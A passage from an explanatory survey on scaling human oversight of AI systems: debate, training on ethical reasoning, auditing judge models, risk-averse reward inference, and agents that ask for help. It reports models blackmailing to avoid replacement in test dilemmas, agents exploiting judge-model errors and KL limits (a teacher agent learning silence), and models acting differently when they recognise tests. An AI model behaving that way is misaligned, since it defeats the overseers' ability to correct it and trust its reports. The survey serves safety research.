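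Their first theorem concerns any question that a program could answer in T steps with S units of memory, if it could ask for human judgments along the way. For every such question there is a form of debate with these properties:

- Each honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computing.
- The verifier, which runs the debate and consults the person, needs on the order of S log T steps.
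- The number of human judgments is a fixed constant, however large T is.
- The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Repeated halving shows how a small amount of human work can be enough. Suppose system A defends a conclusion with an argument of 1,048,576 steps. A first states what the argument has established by the halfway point. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and system B picks a half that does. A then states what the argument has established halfway through that part, and B picks again. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and a person judges it.

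If A is honest, every step is correct, so B loses whichever step it picks. If A's conclusion is wrong and B is honest, B can always lead the debate to an incorrect step. At 30 seconds per step, a person would need about 8,700 hours to check the whole argument but only 30 seconds to settle the debate.

The theorem requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Both systems must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to learn from pretraining and from the debates themselves. The theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Another result in the paper allows for random variation, but neither result would help if people reliably made the same mistake at the decisive step.

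The constant applies to each debate, and training takes many debates. If 100,000 debates each end in one 30-second judgment, people spend about 830 hours judging, which costs nearly $17,000. After training, the systems debate without human judges, and users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

A further difficulty is *obfuscated arguments*, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes as flawed arguments whose flaw is very hard to find. B may know that A's conclusion is false without knowing which of a million plausible steps is wrong. Halving then fails, because B can't tell which half to pick. The 2023 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that an honest debater can carry out the whole computation, which may not be possible for the questions where people most need help.

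In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. This lets the estimator express doubt about an argument without locating the flaw. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn it.

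Long chains of reasoning can violate this condition. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps all being true, lowering the probability of each step from 1 to 0.999 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to about 0.37. The 2025 result replaces an assumption about what debaters can compute with one about the structure of arguments.

*How to Avoid Debate* develops protocols that need only one AI system to persuade the verifier. The theorems about debate show that an honest strategy can win, but experiments are needed to find out whether training leads real systems to that strategy.

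### Teaching reasons instead of cases

An AI model that has learned why some behaviour is wrong may need fewer examples of what to avoid. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could serve its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one, the agent is about to be replaced and has found evidence that the employee responsible for replacing it is having an affair.

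The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on these tests after different kinds of training.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI acting well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
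| An AI advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to those in the test, but the improvement was small. In the last row, the person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet this advice worked as well as 28 times as much material about dilemmas like those in the test.

Claude, rather than people, wrote this advice. It invented the requests, drafted responses and then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the final rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. People worked mainly on the constitution and the design of the procedure, so one document replaced a very large number of assessments.

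Training on the advice also helped in a broader automated audit, where the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits of other situations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

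Other effects of training did not carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" instead of what Claude believes. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

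The results are stronger evidence for training on better responses than for training on reasons. Rewriting a response to fit the constitution changes more than the reasons it gives, and the researchers hypothesize that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of explanations in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on documents discussing a written specification, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. Models trained on documents about different specifications could learn different values from those examples. What a model has already read about why the examples matter can therefore change what it learns from them.

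Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, gives a less favourable overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one kind of training that carried over and another that mostly didn't. They learned this only by testing the models in situations unlike the training, so a developer who relies on a few good explanations still has to run those tests.

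### Errors that every copy shares

The main objection to AI assessors is that they may all make the same mistakes. When three people judge a clip of the kitchen, one may notice a glowing hob that the others miss, but if a judge model misses it, a thousand copies of that model probably will too. Their unanimous verdict looks convincing but contains little more information than a single copy's verdict.

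A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of extra judgments runs out. If the errors of any two judgments have correlation ρ (rho), then n judgments are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, 100 judgments are worth 3.9, and no number of them is worth more than 4. This counts only errors that vary from one situation to another. If the judges give every long answer 2 points too many, averaging does nothing to remove the 2 points.

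Hibbard's simulated people have the same weakness. Averaging over a million of them cancels out individual inconsistencies, but they all come from one learned model of the world. If that model wrongly predicts that people don't mind a robot filming them, every simulated person will be wrong in the same way.

Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's responses, and this worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas. If so, more scores from it would not have helped.

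### Auditing a sample

People can look for shared errors by checking some of the judgments themselves. If a judge model is wrong in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n random checks reveal no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the judgments are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 299 contains no errors is just under 5 per cent. So if people check 299 judgments and find no errors, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong. Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes 459 checks with no errors. For 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs 473 checks to allow for one error in the sample and 628 to allow for two.

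The number of checks needed is the same whether the model has judged a million clips or a billion. Checking 299 clips costs about $100 at one minute each and $20 an hour, while checking 299 transcripts that cost $68 each to read costs about $20,000. A stricter limit on the error rate costs more, because the number of checks is roughly three divided by the limit. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 checks.

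The calculation assumes that the auditors recognize an error when they see one. If they notice only half of the errors, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If they never notice security flaws, no number of checks will reveal that the model overlooks them too. Reading transcripts may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor may see what the model did but not why.

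### When the agent looks for the errors

The audit covers situations drawn at random, but an agent picks the option with the highest score, which is how over-optimization of a reward model arises. Suppose a judge model is wrong in 1 per cent of situations, and each error gives a bad outcome a higher score than any good one. An agent that chooses from 10 random options then has a 10 per cent chance of picking one that is overrated in this way. With 100 options the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99 per cent, so nearly everything the agent does is a mistake even though the judge model's error rate is still 1 per cent.

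An engineer can restore the bound by sampling from the agent's own behaviour after training. If people check 299 of the evenings the robot produces, the result applies to the robot's evenings in general until further training changes its behaviour. If the engineer repeats the audit after each of 100 rounds of training, people make 29,900 checks, which take about 500 hours and cost about $10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that no round with an error rate above 1 per cent has passed the audit, they need 757 checks per round, or 75,700 in all.

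People also learn little about rare disasters from a sample of evenings. If the robot starts a fire on one evening in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 evenings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fire.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, this can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is in real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. Auditing a sample of real use avoids most of this problem, but can begin only after the agent has started work.

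OpenAI therefore supplements fixed tests and observation of real use with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. These agents can find errors that a random sample would almost certainly miss, for the same reason that an agent in training finds them. But if they find none, the engineer can't turn that result into a bound like 1 per cent, because a more capable agent might still succeed.

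## Acting in situations nobody has assessed

An agent needs fewer assessments if it recognizes situations where its reward function may be wrong and either avoids them or asks a person what to do.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular surroundings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot later comes to a patch of lava, it drives in because her function has no penalty for lava.

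*Inverse reward design* treats the written function as evidence of what Alice wanted in the surroundings she designed it for. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function the better it worked there:

P(written function | true reward function) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written function produces in those surroundings, and β is higher for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward function. Alice's surroundings contained no lava, so functions that differ only in how they score lava have the same V. After seeing the function she wrote, the robot is therefore as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

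Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step loses one. The direct route takes five steps and crosses lava once, while a detour takes nine. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for crossing lava.

| Value of crossing lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that takes Alice's function literally gives lava a value of 0 and crosses it. A robot that maximizes the average also crosses it, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot chooses the route with the best worst case, here the detour.

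The worst case depends on where each candidate function sets its zero. Adding 100 points to every outcome under one candidate doesn't change which route scores highest, but that candidate can then never be the worst case. The researchers therefore pick a reference behaviour that scores zero under every candidate. If the reference is standing still, a very uncertain robot tends not to move. In their tests, the average behaviour from the design surroundings worked better, probably because the robot could usually find a similar route.

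The method worked reliably in simulated grids when the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements and no indicator for lava. It still mostly avoided the lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those measurements, but it did worse when a program first classified every square as grass, dirt or target. The behaviour the robot had to explain then depended on these labels, which are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so it was harder to work out which rewards fitted. No people took part in these experiments. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to the true reward.

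This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the table, the detour saves 6 points if lava is harmful but gives up 14 if it is valuable. If the robot could ask Alice and then take the better route, it would average 17 points instead of 11. The researchers expect such follow-up questions to be essential.

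### Designing for one environment at a time

The same idea can make the reward function easier to write. Engineers usually adjust a single function until it works in all their test environments, but a change that improves behavior in one environment often worsens it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate function for each environment. A program treats each function as evidence about a common true reward and combines this evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

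Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Participants saw the path the robot should take and moved sliders, one for each feature, until the robot took it. Everyone tried both methods. The researchers then measured how well the resulting rewards worked in new environments. Designing rewards separately took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret.

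These environments suited separate design, so three further experiments varied their difficulty, their number and how many of the relevant features each contained. Separate design still took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was largest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With two features, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, the designer had to set every weight each time. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

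For a kitchen robot, this means a designer could write one reward for a home with a cat and no vase, and another for a home with a vase and no cat. The study doesn't show how well people would do without a correct path to copy. The combined reward also provides little information about features that none of the environments contained. Ratner and colleagues had the robot maximize the average over the possible rewards, which in the lava example leads it straight across the lava.

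### The cost of watching everything

A person can protect a robot from unfamiliar dangers by watching it constantly and stopping it in time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and blocked actions that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person and took over.

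The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognize. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Some deaths remained because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, the penalized agent forgot how bad a catastrophe was after avoiding it for a while.

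Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

C = t × N = t × ρ × N_cat

where t is the time per judgment and N the number of situations the person judges. N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of situations the person sees for each one. If a judgment takes one second, the Blocker needs 1,000 examples and one situation in 10,000 is catastrophic, the work takes about 2,800 hours and costs $56,000 at $20 an hour. The researchers concluded in 2017 that their method would need years of human time for other Atari games.

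Later work reduced some of these factors. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), researchers sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so the agent kept producing examples. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds, and the whole job took three hours for two tasks and five for a third. The only danger was an obstacle that anyone could recognize at a glance, so the result doesn't show that people can label subtle dangers as quickly.

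Another approach is to involve people only when failure would be serious. The program in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) chooses between a human demonstration and the robot's own controller. People carried out 281 of 1,200 attempts at pushing a block when the penalty for a failure was three times that for a demonstration, and 421 when it was seven times.

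People who intervene also make mistakes. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were used to operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated one on three tasks. Only 52 to 70 per cent of their corrections were better than the robot's own action.

### When the agent decides to ask

An agent that asks for help doesn't need someone to watch its every step. Without help or prior knowledge, no learning method can guarantee safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't switch afterwards.

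*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives such an agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for it. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, say 95 per cent, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It may also defer if the mentor would do much better under a model drawn at random.

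Suppose the kitchen robot has never started a fire. One of its models matches the real world except that all rewards are zero after the first fire. No observation can count against this model until there is a fire. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot chooses something else or asks. Nobody has to describe fires to the robot or assess one. The same argument applies to any other event that has never happened, if the event is simple enough for one of the models to detect.

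Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent never being the first to cause such an event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is how probable the model with the fire is compared with the true one. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires the agent to ignore no more than one part in 100 billion of its probability. If the mentor acts first until w has risen to one half, one part in 200,000 is enough.

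They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. These results require the true world to be among the agent's models, the mentor's behaviour to be among its models of the mentor, and real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The results don't specify how many questions the agent asks before questions become rare. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple models.

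Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without enough structure, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided for certain. This holds even though they assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

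The proof divides the situations into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing one doesn't help the agent find the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks in 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. If situations range from 0 to 1 and the slope is 1, a wrong guess adds only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. But over a million steps, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof makes the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions, so the agent eventually can't ask in every section.

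The agent can safely ask the mentor less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent follows its best guess at the rule when the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation, and asks otherwise. Its extra risk compared with the mentor's then approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks. Plaut and colleagues later extended this to an agent that must also earn high reward.

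Their bound on the share of steps with a question is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. The table ignores constant factors.

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

The bound grows for the same reason as the grid bound, because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. The actual number of questions may be lower, and the researchers expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would help considerably. But the result gives no reason to expect an agent with twenty features to stop asking people questions soon.

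### When features come apart

An agent can also notice that its reward function has become ambiguous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher interviewed in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, uses *model splintering* to mean that the concepts behind a goal have stopped fitting the world. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal sensibly to the new circumstances. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this, since a car painted a new colour is still a car, for example, and sometimes there are several.

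*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI system that gets a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". In its training data, the people who click also smile, so the reward could be for clicking or for smiling. Later, some people smile and leave without clicking, while bored people click at random. The reward then splinters, because different ways of describing it now lead to different behaviour.

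The essay proposes a test in which the system keeps several simple reward functions that fit the data. It compares the reward it could get by maximizing each one separately with what it could get by maximizing their average. If one policy earns 10 for smiles and 10 for clicks, both figures are 10 and the difference is zero. But if one available policy earns 10 for smiles and 2 for clicks, and another earns the reverse, each function alone could reach 10 while the average could reach only 6. Once the difference passes a threshold, the system asks people about cases that distinguish the functions, or acts conservatively by giving more weight to the lowest-scoring function.

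This could save many assessments. The kitchen robot's training might fit both "the sink is empty" and "the plates are clean and in the cupboard". When the robot works out that it could throw the plates in the bin, which would meet only the first goal, it can ask people one question to find out which goal they meant. People don't need to assess the evenings when the two goals agree.

The system still has to find the right candidates. Armstrong describes a test in which images labelled "zero" show two handwritten zeros, one above the other, and images labelled "one" show two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is another feature that could explain the labels. The program learns which features matter from unlabelled images. If many of these have a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ.

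Armstrong regards how far this extends to human values as a question for experiment. He believes that a system trained on videos of happy people could find "real people are happy" among its simpler explanations, along with "the screen shows happy people", but he hasn't proved it. He also says that advice stops working once a system is capable enough to predict how people will answer differently worded questions, because it can then choose its own reward by choosing the wording. The proposed remedy is to have people label some questions as manipulative, but he expects that to fail too if the system becomes capable enough.

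### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers of language models limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The original model imitates human writing, so the limit should keep the trained model from doing things people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit gives less protection than it seems to.

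The original model only predicts what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because there is little evidence to rule them out. If it gives one such action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that always takes this action has a divergence of only about 6.9 from the predictor, which may be within the limit, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

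Most of the divergence also comes when the agent first starts behaving strangely. After a while, the predictor assigns a high probability to more strange behaviour, so continuing adds little divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations. After any simple event that has never happened before, the agent can switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The divergence this requires depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal, not on how long the agent continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. For example, developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but still encounter unprecedented road conditions.

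The researchers looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral wrote those replies and also supplied the familiar behaviour from which the teacher's divergence was measured. When the limit on total divergence was 20 for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently.

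A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour the original model would show in roughly one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to friendly remarks with repeated silence even that often. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained agents' in 85 per cent of comparisons at the lower limit and 89 per cent at the higher one. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. The argument about advanced agents also depends on the most rewarding behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment didn't test.

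Their alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It considers every plausible model of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model predicts that the owner would put a towel on the counter with probability 0.9 and on the hob with probability 0.1, while another gives 0.7 to the counter and 0.3 to the rack. The imitator gives 0.7 to the counter and nothing to the hob or the rack. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a requirement to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as a requirement to stay close to the owner.

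An earlier theorem limits how often the system asks questions. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). This bound grows more slowly than the one with many features, but its constant can be very large, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the system. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may prevent a system from doing much better than people.

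### What counts as familiar

Frequent questions take a lot of time even if each one is short. If the kitchen robot makes 200 decisions an evening and asks about 5 per cent of them, it interrupts its owners ten times. At 30 seconds each, the interruptions take about 30 hours a year, or about $600 of the owners' time at $20 an hour. If the robot avoids unfamiliar situations instead, it takes none of their time, but it may refuse to use a new dishwasher. Stopping isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

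The robot can ask less often if it treats more situations as familiar, but to do this it must know which differences matter. If it compares every pixel of its camera picture, a new tablecloth makes the whole kitchen unfamiliar. If it compares only the positions of objects, a towel on a hot hob looks the same as a towel on a cold one. In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to treat them as very different.

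Plaut and colleagues require the agent to calculate how far a new situation is from the nearest one it has asked about, but not to know the features behind this measure. They assume it does this calculation perfectly, and acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. Asking people which features matter could improve the measure, but would take more human time at the start.

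Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't measure distances, but its guarantee covers only events that it can identify from its own history of actions and observations. A robot without a heat sensor may have the same history whether the hob is hot or cold. If it has often put a towel on the hob without harm, it has a precedent for doing so again.
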